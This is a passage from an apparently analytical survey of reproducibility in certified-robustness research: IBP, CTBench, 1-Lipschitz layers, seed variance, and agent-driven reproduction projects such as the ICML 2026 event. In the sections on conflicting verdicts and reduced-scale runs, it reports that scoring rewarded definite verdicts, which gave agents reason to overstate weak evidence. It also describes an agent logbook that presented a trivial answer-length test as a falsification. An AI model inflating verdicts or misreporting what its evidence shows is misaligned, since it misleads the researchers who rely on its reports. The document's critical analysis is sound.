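| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32.04% | 31.56% | 27.32% |

On MNIST, where the group copied the original settings exactly, the results match to within 0.4 points, which is good evidence that the basic method works as described. The 2/255 row is harder to interpret because the footnote on the attack loss covers only 8/255, and Zhang and colleagues may have used a different bound to check their networks at 2/255. The figure for this row is the solver's 50.02% in the June version of their paper and the 44.12% from interval bounds in the November version.

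The training ε can matter as much as the loss. The original team trained at ε = 0.2 for the MNIST test at ε = 0.1. In the June version, Zhang and colleagues trained and tested at 0.1, and their best small IBP network with the original balance of losses reached a certified accuracy of only 94.76%. Part of the shortfall was probably overfitting. One of their CROWN-IBP networks had a certified accuracy of 99.99% on the training images but 94.37% on the test images, and a penalty on large weights raised the test figure to 96.40%.

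IBP training can also fail. Among eight medium-sized networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the median certified accuracy was 24.41%, but the worst reached 2.07%. Someone who trained only that network might have concluded that the method did not work.

Training every method on the same schedule can favor some methods over others. On MNIST, a longer schedule with larger batches raised CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy at ε = 0.4 from 87.16% to 87.94%, but lowered IBP's results by one to two points. Zhang and colleagues therefore used different schedules for the two methods. A common protocol has to equalize either the settings or the effort spent tuning them.

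### CTBench

In CTBench, a 2025 conference paper, Mao and colleagues implemented six certified-training methods in one code library and used each to train the same network design, CNN7, which has seven convolutional and linear layers. For each dataset and ε, they trained with every method for the same number of epochs. They tuned each method's own settings, then certified every network with MN-BaB, a complete verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

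The two older methods are IBP, in an improved form from 2021, and CROWN-IBP. The four newer ones loosen the training bound, because strict interval bounds restrict a network heavily:

- SABR applies interval bounds only to a small box around an adversarial example.
- TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.
- STAPS combines SABR and TAPS.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of an attack loss and an interval loss.

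The newer training losses are no longer true upper bounds, but the certificates are still valid because a sound verifier computes them after training.

While building the library, Mao and colleagues found two faults in how earlier programs handled batch normalization, which during training rescales each channel by the mean and variance of the current batch. Some programs split each batch to save memory and then used the statistics of each piece instead of the whole batch. Others used long-run averages for the attack but the current batch's statistics for the ordinary loss, so a single training step involved two slightly different networks. These details are missing from the papers, and Mao and colleagues remark that they can be found only by reading the code carefully.

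The table compares IBP with the newer method that did best after retraining. All figures are certified accuracies in %, and the lead is in percentage points.

| Dataset and ε | IBP, published → retrained | Newer method, published → retrained | Lead, published → retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95 → 98.26 | TAPS, 98.39 → 98.52 | 0.44 → 0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10 → 93.80 | TAPS, 93.62 → 93.95 | 0.52 → 0.15 |
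| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85 → 55.99 | MTL-IBP, 63.24 → 64.41 | 10.39 → 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97 → 35.28 | MTL-IBP, 35.44 → 35.41 | 0.47 → 0.13 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87 → 19.82 | MTL-IBP, 26.09 → 27.73 | 8.22 → 7.91 |

Retraining raised certified accuracy in 26 of the 30 combinations of method, dataset and ε, so most of the published figures were too low. The older methods gained the most. IBP rose by an average of 1.3 points over the five pairs of dataset and ε, and CROWN-IBP by 1.6, while the four newer methods rose by between 0.2 and 0.6. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, CROWN-IBP was slightly worse than IBP in the published results but slightly better after retraining. On Tiny ImageNet, CROWN-IBP overtook both SABR and TAPS.

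Mao and colleagues conclude that the claimed advantages shrink significantly, which is true at larger values of ε, where about 70% of the lead disappeared. But MTL-IBP kept most of its large leads at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, so the newer methods help when ε is small.

Whether any lead remains at the larger values of ε is doubtful. Averaged over three random seeds, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 34.99% for IBP and 35.23% for MTL-IBP, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.18. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. On MNIST at 0.3, all six networks certified the same 9,180 of the 10,000 test images, and none certified another 452. Every difference between the methods therefore comes from the remaining 368 images, and TAPS leads IBP by 15 images.

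CTBench's own figures are probably a little too high. Mao and colleagues appear to have tuned the settings on the same images they used for the final results, and the main results come from one fixed seed. In 23 of the 30 cases, the main figure is higher than the average over three seeds, as would be expected if the tuning had partly selected settings that happened to suit that seed. The bias affects all six methods, so it matters less for comparing them than for reproducing the exact figures.

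Mao and colleagues warn that the effects of repairing the code and tuning the settings cannot be properly separated, because the repaired batch normalization allows settings that the old code ruled out. For IBP on MNIST at 0.3, the old settings gave 93.18% in the new code, compared with the published 93.10%, and tuning raised this to 93.80%. They also trained a smaller network, CNN5, with the same settings in their own library and in an earlier one. IBP reached 92.88% in theirs and 81.81% in the other, while the gap for MTL-IBP was only about one point. They had tuned those settings on CNN7 in their own library, which probably gave it an advantage, but the test shows that copying settings into another program can lower the result by 11 points.

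The choice of verifier matters even more. Mao and colleagues certified the same CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 in three ways:

| Training method | Interval bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

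Interval bounds exactly reverse MN-BaB's ranking, although all the figures are valid. By contrast, MN-BaB and OVAL, another complete verifier, gave different results for only 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255.

### Comparing 1-Lipschitz layers

CTBench covers only the maximum norm. For the Euclidean norm, many researchers build networks from 1-Lipschitz layers, whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design, so the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. The designs differ in how they keep each convolution within this limit, which greatly affects training time and memory.

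Comparisons in the original papers mix several kinds of evidence. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced a design called CPL, compares CPL with retrained versions of two other designs, SOC and Cayley. For an improved version of SOC, it takes the figures from the paper on that version, because the code was not yet public.

In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) trained seven layer designs with the same overall architecture, loss function and optimizer. They fixed the training time at 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 GPU, so slower designs trained for fewer epochs. For each combination of design, network size and dataset, they tried 16 random choices of learning rate and weight decay and selected the best on images held out from the training set, which avoids the tuning problem in CTBench.

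These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 36/255 after 24 hours, for networks ranging from about 1.5 million parameters (XS) to 100 million (L):

| Design | XS | S | M | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 61.3% | 62.9% | 66.3% | 65.4% |
| CPL | 62.5% | 64.2% | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| LOT | 63.4% | 64.6% | 58.7% | – |
| SLL | 61.0% | 62.0% | 62.8% | 62.3% |
| AOL | 59.1% | 60.8% | 61.0% | 61.5% |
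| BCOP | 58.5% | 59.3% | 60.5% | 61.5% |
| Cayley | 59.5% | 61.1% | 61.0% | 60.1% |

LOT ranks first at the two smaller sizes but last at size M, probably because its slow calculations leave time for too few epochs at that size. At size L, it did not fit in the GPU's 80 GB of memory. A team with a faster GPU or more time could get a different ranking from the same code.

The ranking also depends on the dataset. LOT did best on Tiny ImageNet, and CPL on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. In *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, Prach and Lampert (2022) described their AOL design as "on par with most existing methods". In the later comparison, AOL's best result on CIFAR-10 was equal to BCOP's and slightly above Cayley's, but 1.3 to 4.8 points below those of the other four designs, some of which are newer. On Tiny ImageNet, AOL came third. Prach and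 Lampert also took part in the later study, so AOL's middling results suggest that they did not favour their own design.

Prach and colleagues did not aim to match the original papers' figures, so a result below the published one is not a failed reproduction. They point out that record results often come from large networks and long training, which makes it hard to compare the methods themselves. They also changed the CPL and SLL designs by adding an activation function between layers. These layers don't need a separate one, but it improved the results. Where a paper and its code described different algorithms, they based their analysis of computing requirements on the code.

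Some designs also trained unreliably. Numerical errors stopped the small CPL network from completing the 10-hour and 24-hour runs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Prach and colleagues note that CPL is sensitive to its initial weights. The largest BCOP network on Imagenette ended with an accuracy of 9.8%, about the same as random guessing among the dataset's ten classes.

Three of the designs enforce the limit only approximately, and retraining would repeat any error this causes. CPL relies on power iteration, SOC cuts off an infinite series after 12 terms, and LOT stops an iterative method after 10 steps.

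### Network architecture and generated images

One network's certified accuracy can be more than twice another's, even with the same dataset, norm and ε. Tobler and colleagues used their Dafny program to certify a dense ReLU network that reached 35.95% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.141, while an advanced convolutional network has reached 78.1%. A reader who compared only these figures might suspect a fault in the certifier.

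A better certifier could not fully close the 42-point gap, because the dense network's certified accuracy cannot exceed its ordinary accuracy of 57.74%. At least 20 of those points must be due to the network and its training.

The comparison of 1-Lipschitz layers helps to explain the rest because it uses the same radius, 36/255, or 0.141. Its best network reached 66.3% after one day of training on one graphics card, using only the standard training images with random crops and flips. Changing from a dense network to a good convolutional one, with suitable training, can therefore account for about 30 points without extra data.

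The remaining 12 points could come from larger networks, longer training or extra training images generated by another AI model. Evidence about the share due to generated images is only indirect. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) lists the largest improvement reported in each of 11 papers on certified robustness. For a 2024 paper on training with generated data, that improvement is 3.95 points. If the 78.1% network gained about as much, generated images would account for about a third of the remaining 12 points and less than a tenth of the whole gap.

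Le and Cao's list also includes two 1-Lipschitz designs that appeared after the comparison by Prach and colleagues. Block reflector layers (2025) improve results by up to 2.7 points, and LipNeXt (2026), which scales to billions of parameters, by up to 8 points. Both figures come from the papers that introduced the designs, so they should be treated with the same caution as the claims that CTBench re-examined.

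### Variation between seeds

Retraining results vary by chance because the random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training images. Le and Cao trained ten small residual networks on MNIST with different seeds and stopped each one when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

The networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007 in the maximum norm, however, their certified robustness averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, and the best and worst networks were 83 points apart. Le and Cao also trained ten networks to recognize frost in photographs of Mars. The standard deviation of those networks' certified robustness was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on ε.

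The spread on MNIST reflects real differences between the networks. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.966. The Mars networks differed much less from one another, and their correlation fell as low as 0.311. Le and Cao take this as a sign that a lucky seed may not do as well on new images, but with such small differences and only 50 images in each half, chance alone would weaken the correlation.

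The 28.9-point spread depends heavily on the choice of ε. Average certified robustness on MNIST fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. The spread therefore corresponds to a difference of about 0.001 in ε, or 14% of 0.007, and the networks' typical certified radii probably differed by only about that much. The verifier also has to finish within five minutes, so some of the spread may come from differences in how hard the networks are to verify.

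More importantly, Le and Cao used ordinary training, with no bound or attack in the loss. Certified training gives far more stable results at MNIST's usual ε of 0.3, which is more than 40 times as large as theirs. In CTBench, the standard deviation over three seeds ranged from 0.03 to 0.68 points across all 30 cases. Zhang and colleagues ran CROWN-IBP five times on each of ten small MNIST networks, and most of their standard deviations were 0.3 points or less, although one reached 0.9.

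Le and Cao go too far when they conclude that the improvements in the 11 papers are likely to be unconvincing. They compare the variation among ordinarily trained networks with gains from methods that mostly change how networks are trained or built. The largest gain they list for SABR is 7.26 points, more than ten times SABR's largest standard deviation in CTBench. Their statistical test for the Mars networks uses the largest of six standard deviations, 11.8 points, while the other five lie between 4.9 and 6.3. The paper by Zhang and colleagues, one of the 11, gives standard deviations in an appendix, although Le and Cao state that none of the papers reports any measure of uncertainty.

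A team that retrains an ordinary network and certifies it at a single ε could miss a published figure by 30 points or more without making a mistake. Reporting certified robustness over a range of ε would show whether the networks really differ or the chosen ε falls where certified robustness drops steeply.

Selective reporting creates a smaller but more systematic gap. According to Mao and colleagues, the published figures they compared with CTBench were the best of three seeds. A team that repeats the training exactly but runs it only once has a three-in-four chance of falling short of such a figure. On average, the best of three runs is about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which is at most 0.6 points for the spreads in CTBench.

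## Large reproduction projects and how they report gaps

Zhang, Chen and colleagues learned from the original team about the missing loss term in interval bound propagation. Most people who try to reproduce a result get much less help. Projects that cover dozens or thousands of papers can't spend months on each gap, so they rely on standard reports and verdicts, which usually record whether a result was reproduced but not why an attempt failed.

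### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at ICLR in 2018. Participants pick a published paper, try to reproduce it and report what happened. The instructions for the first edition, *ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge* (2017), required participants to identify which parts of a paper they could reproduce and what resources this took (computation, time, people and communication with the authors), rather than report only "a simple Pass / Fail outcome".

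The organizers of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge still write, on their *MLRC 2026* page (2026), that a paper is never simply reproducible or not, and that a well-documented failure is as valuable as a confirmation. The Challenge is now an official track of the NeurIPS conference, and its papers must first pass review at a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The page lists 16 accepted papers, which their authors will present in Sydney on December 10.

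Reports for the Challenge usually open with a summary under fixed headings: scope, methodology, results, what was easy, what was difficult, and communication with the original authors. A university course used the same headings in its *Rubric for Reproducibility Projects*, under which a final report can earn up to 20 points for its code, 20 for experiments beyond the original paper, and 5 for comparing its results with the published ones. Another 5 points are for discussing the wider implications of the results, whether the paper was reproducible and, if not, what prevented it. Students who would need more experiments to explain a difference should say so, but they don't have to run any.

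A team can complete every section of the template and still leave a gap unexplained, such as the 4.2-point gap for one network in the rerun of Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing. The section on contact with the original authors is probably the most useful for finding causes. No heading prompts a team to give the norm, the input scale or the verifier's time limit, and without these details readers can't tell whether two certified accuracies are comparable.

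Reports that don't identify causes are also less useful to later researchers. *SciCoQA* (2026), a test of how well AI models find mismatches between papers and their code, draws partly on reproducibility reports. Its instructions for extracting mismatches exclude any report that describes only a difference in results. They also exclude mismatches in settings such as the learning rate, because users can normally change these. They would presumably exclude an unreported training ε too, although it affects certified accuracy.

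Overall success rates depend on which attempts a project counts. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to replicate 30 highly cited AI studies. They excluded eight because they could not get the data or hardware. Of the remaining 22, they reproduced six and partially reproduced five, which they report as a 50% success rate. If they had counted all 30 studies, the rate would be 37%.

### The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions event

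Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and alphaXiv, which makes a tool for reproducing papers with AI agents, ran a much larger project from July 15 to August 2, 2026. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), participants chose papers from the ICML conference, had coding agents test the papers' claims, and published the results as logbooks.

Hugging Face's guide for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required a page for each major claim and a bundle of all scripts, settings and outputs. The software recorded every command with its output and running time. Agents had to attempt an independent reproduction even if the authors had released no code. Each logbook needed a table comparing its scope, hardware and cost with those of a full replication. The guide did not require an explanation for any mismatch.

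An automated judge then gave a verdict on each claim. Hugging Face (2026) explains how the verdicts earned points:

| Verdict | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 2 | the agent fully reproduced the claim |
| Falsified | 2 | the agent fully refuted the claim |
| Toy | 1 | the agent reproduced the claim only at a reduced scale or scope |
| Inconclusive | 0 | the evidence did not settle the claim |

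In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive because material was missing or the tests were too small.

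The 23% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the judge was wrong. If a paper has five true claims, each with an independent 5% chance of a mistaken "falsified" verdict, the chance that at least one gets that verdict is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The real error rate could be lower or higher, but even a small one would matter when a single "falsified" verdict is enough to flag a paper.

The confirmed problems include a flawed robustness theorem, a loss function that differed between the theory and the code, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler symbols that make texts equally long. The theorem is the most relevant to robustness bounds, because rerunning the original code would not normally expose such an error. Some authors have confirmed findings about their papers and begun corrections. Other claimed falsifications proved wrong when people reviewed them. Hugging Face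 froze all verdicts at the deadline, so these incorrect verdicts presumably remain on the public leaderboard.

A separate project, SAI, reported a lower success rate for the same conference's most prestigious papers. SAI, co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, examined all 168 papers selected for oral presentation and completed 105 reproductions. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, SAI reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight. A low score does not mean that most of a paper's claims are false, because claims failed on missing files, broken software and incomplete instructions as well as on results that did not match.

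### Conflicting verdicts

Abid counted 242 papers on which independent teams reached conflicting results. According to a comment on a post by ProCreations, the participant who came second, the event's public data include 405 claims that the judge marked "verified" in some logbooks and "falsified" in others. Of ProCreations' 267 falsifications, 142 were of claims marked "verified" in another agent's logbook.

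One conflict concerned a corollary that covers values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations's agent tested α = 2/3 at 60 network widths and found that the result failed, and the judge marked the claim "falsified". Another participant's agent tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 at three widths. It also saw a failure at 0.66 but attributed this to slow convergence, and the judge marked the claim "verified". According to the comment, the judge had assessed each logbook on its own evidence, so the verdict applies to the logbook rather than the paper.

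A robustness certificate covers every input within a radius, so one valid counterexample outweighs any number of logbooks that record none. Someone therefore has to check the counterexample instead of counting the logbooks on each side.

The points system rewarded definite verdicts, whether they confirmed or refuted a paper. The first-place participant submitted 363 logbooks, about 19 a day. Of the 1,941 claims in them, the judge marked 1,770 verified, 160 falsified, three toy and eight inconclusive. That participant may have chosen papers that were easy to test. Still, an agent earns nothing for admitting that it could not settle a claim, so agents have a reason to overstate weak evidence.

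The comment also reports that one language model, GLM-5.2, issued every verdict. If it tends to miss a certain kind of error, adding more logbooks will not correct this, just as agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if both use the same faulty library. Hugging Face had people check the winning logbooks before awarding prizes, but they could not have checked most of the 6,816 as carefully.

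### Audits of released code

Other projects check a paper's claims against its code instead of trying to reproduce its results. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues present AuditOwl, an AI system that does this, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. They ran it on 100 randomly chosen empirical papers, and it could retrieve code for 87 of them. A second pass tried to refute each finding before the system reported it.

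AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them high or medium severity. Most were missing code or differences between what the paper describes and what the code does. Only 8% of papers had code that it could locate for every result it traced.

The findings seem reliable. Eleven machine-learning researchers reviewed 120 of them and judged two (1.7%) incorrect and ten correct but trivial. With a sample this small, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a less precise system, which looks for mistakes in formulas, calculations, figures and tables. Experts confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged, so about one in six was a false alarm. The two rates are not directly comparable, because checking a derivation is a different task from checking whether a file exists.

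Neither rate shows how many errors the system missed. *SciCoQA* gives some indication, because it includes 92 real mismatches that researchers knew about. The best model found 46.7% of them, according to *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*. Newer models probably find more, but an audit that reports no mismatches is still weak evidence that the code matches the paper.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, collected known problems from GitHub, where most researchers publish code and users report difficulties as "issues". They gathered 7,553 issues about reproducibility from 1,149 conference papers. AI agents received each paper and its code, but not the issues or internet access, and listed the problems they expected users to meet. The agents could read the code but not run it.

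The best agent was Codex with the model GPT-5.5. For papers from ICLR 2026, its first ten findings included the exact problem behind 25.4% of the issues, and either that problem or a related one for 58.1%. In 89.7% of the papers, at least one finding was related to a reported issue. GPT-5.5 also judged whether the findings matched, both for this agent and for the others, which may partly explain its lead.

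Li and colleagues report a false-positive rate of at most 3.5%, but this covers only one kind of false alarm. They gave the agents code whose authors had already fixed a known problem, and counted an error only if an agent still reported that problem. They also examined 89 cases in which the agent's top finding did not match the paper's only reported issue, and found concrete evidence in the code for all 89 findings.

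They also sorted the issues into four categories:

| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| Crash immediate | the program fails at the start |
| Crash late | the program fails after running for some time |
| Silent wrong setup | the settings or files differ from what the paper describes |
| Silent wrong number | the program runs but produces a wrong result |

Between 52% and 59% of the issues were silent wrong setups, and the agents found these most reliably. They had more trouble with late crashes and silent wrong numbers, which often show up only when someone runs the code. Many errors in robustness bounds are silent wrong numbers. A program that leaves out √2 or stops power iteration too early runs normally and prints a plausible radius.

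GitHub issues are also a poor way to discover such errors, because users usually report problems that stop them from working, and an inflated radius doesn't. The collection excludes papers without any reported issue, so it can't show how common reproducibility problems are.

### Failed attempts

A failed reproduction may be the fault of the person or agent who attempted it. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested four AI agents on reproducing the central claims of machine-learning papers. The best success rate was 41% when the authors had released code, data and weights, and 15% when the agent had to rebuild the method from the paper. The agents left most of their computing allowance unused, so many of the failures are probably weak evidence about the papers.

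Stronger agents were less likely to rebuild a method without checking it against the paper, but no less likely to measure the wrong released file. That mistake would be serious for a robustness bound because authors often release several networks trained at different ε, so the reproduced bound could differ from the published one even if the paper and the certifier were both correct.

A project can reduce this risk by asking the authors before it reaches a verdict. The audit in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) covered 74 figures and 59 tables. For each one, one agent checked the result and another verified the check. People compared the regenerated plots with the published ones. Ten papers with unresolved problems went through a second round, and the authors could then clarify or revise whatever remained.

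This would have helped Moulton and colleagues, because the survey's authors could have pointed them to the right column of the table. But authors can be wrong about their own work, so their explanation needs testing, for example by comparing results with and without the missing loss term.

The organizers of the ICML event allowed several teams to work on the same paper, which can reveal mistakes by any one of them. They also required a public record of the agent's session for the two special prizes, one of which was for the best falsification or negative result, but made it optional for everyone else. Readers can use this record to check which file the agent loaded and which settings it used.

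### Reduced-scale runs

Full reproductions are expensive, so many participants in the ICML event ran smaller versions of the original experiments. SAI estimated a median cost of about $8,900 per paper, with costs above $100,000 for 17 papers. In contrast, Li and colleagues' best agent, which only read the code, cost an average of $1.26 per run.

A scaled-down reproduction may test a different claim from the original. One logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, examined a claim about how to train a language model to behave honestly. With access only to a finished model, the agent gave it five mathematics problems. Correct answers averaged 349 words and incorrect ones 160, which the logbook presented as evidence against the claim. Although the logbook was labelled as toy-scale, the attempt should have counted as inconclusive, because nobody ran the training method and answer length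 provides almost no evidence about its effect.

Hugging Face reserved the "toy" label for runs with less data, a simpler task or a much smaller model. An agent could replace a commercial language model with a similar open one and still earn full points, as long as the model was not the paper's own contribution. This rule makes sense for papers that use a language model as a component, but it would not work for robustness certificates, because a certificate for one network does not carry over to a similar one.

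A single "toy" label for all scaled-down reproductions of robustness bounds would cover runs that differ greatly in what they can establish. Testing fewer images only adds random error, while using fewer noisy copies of each image in randomized smoothing biases the result downwards. A result from a smaller network would not show whether the published figure was correct.

An experiment's size matters much less when the aim is to refute a theorem. Pauli and colleagues disproved the lemma behind LipSDP-Network with a two-neuron counterexample, and a larger experiment could not have made the refutation stronger. But a small test that finds no counterexample provides little support for a theorem about all networks.

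### Matching figures and sound bounds

The guide for the ICML event includes an example of a good log entry, in which an agent measured a score of 0.841 against a published 0.843 and declared the claim reproduced "within noise". That is reasonable for an ordinary performance score, but certified accuracy could match just as closely even if the certificates were false. GloRo's bugs, for example, did not affect its benchmark figures.

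Comparing the paper with the code does not solve the problem either. The table shows how four errors from earlier sections would probably look to someone who ran the original code and to someone who compared it with the paper:

| Error | Rerun against published figure | Code against paper |
|---|---|---|
| False lemma in LipSDP-Network | match | match |
| GloRo's handling of ties | match | differ |
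| Wrong rule for residual blocks in an appendix | match | differ |
| Comparison with the wrong published figures | differ | match |

The false lemma passes both tests even though it can produce invalid bounds. The misprint in the appendix would count as a discrepancy, but the code is probably right. The comparison with the wrong figures would count as a failed reproduction, although it does not show an error in the original work.

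Claim-by-claim verdicts could handle these cases if the list of claims included the soundness guarantee. One claim would be that a network reaches a certain certified accuracy, and another that the program never issues a false certificate. GloRo's original certifier could then be "verified" on the first and "falsified" on the second. If the list covers only the numbers in a paper's tables, nobody gets credit for testing soundness.

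The Challenge's emphasis on going beyond the original paper may be a better fit. NeurIPS asks for studies that test the limits of a claim and extend it to new settings, which would include running a certifier on networks with rescaled weights, large biases or tied scores. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* for the 2026 track welcomes confirmations, partial replications and failures.

Abid also argues that agents still need people to spot flawed assumptions. An agent told to reproduce a table will normally accept the theorem behind it. To test a bound properly, someone has to also ask the agent to look for a counterexample, and then check any it finds.
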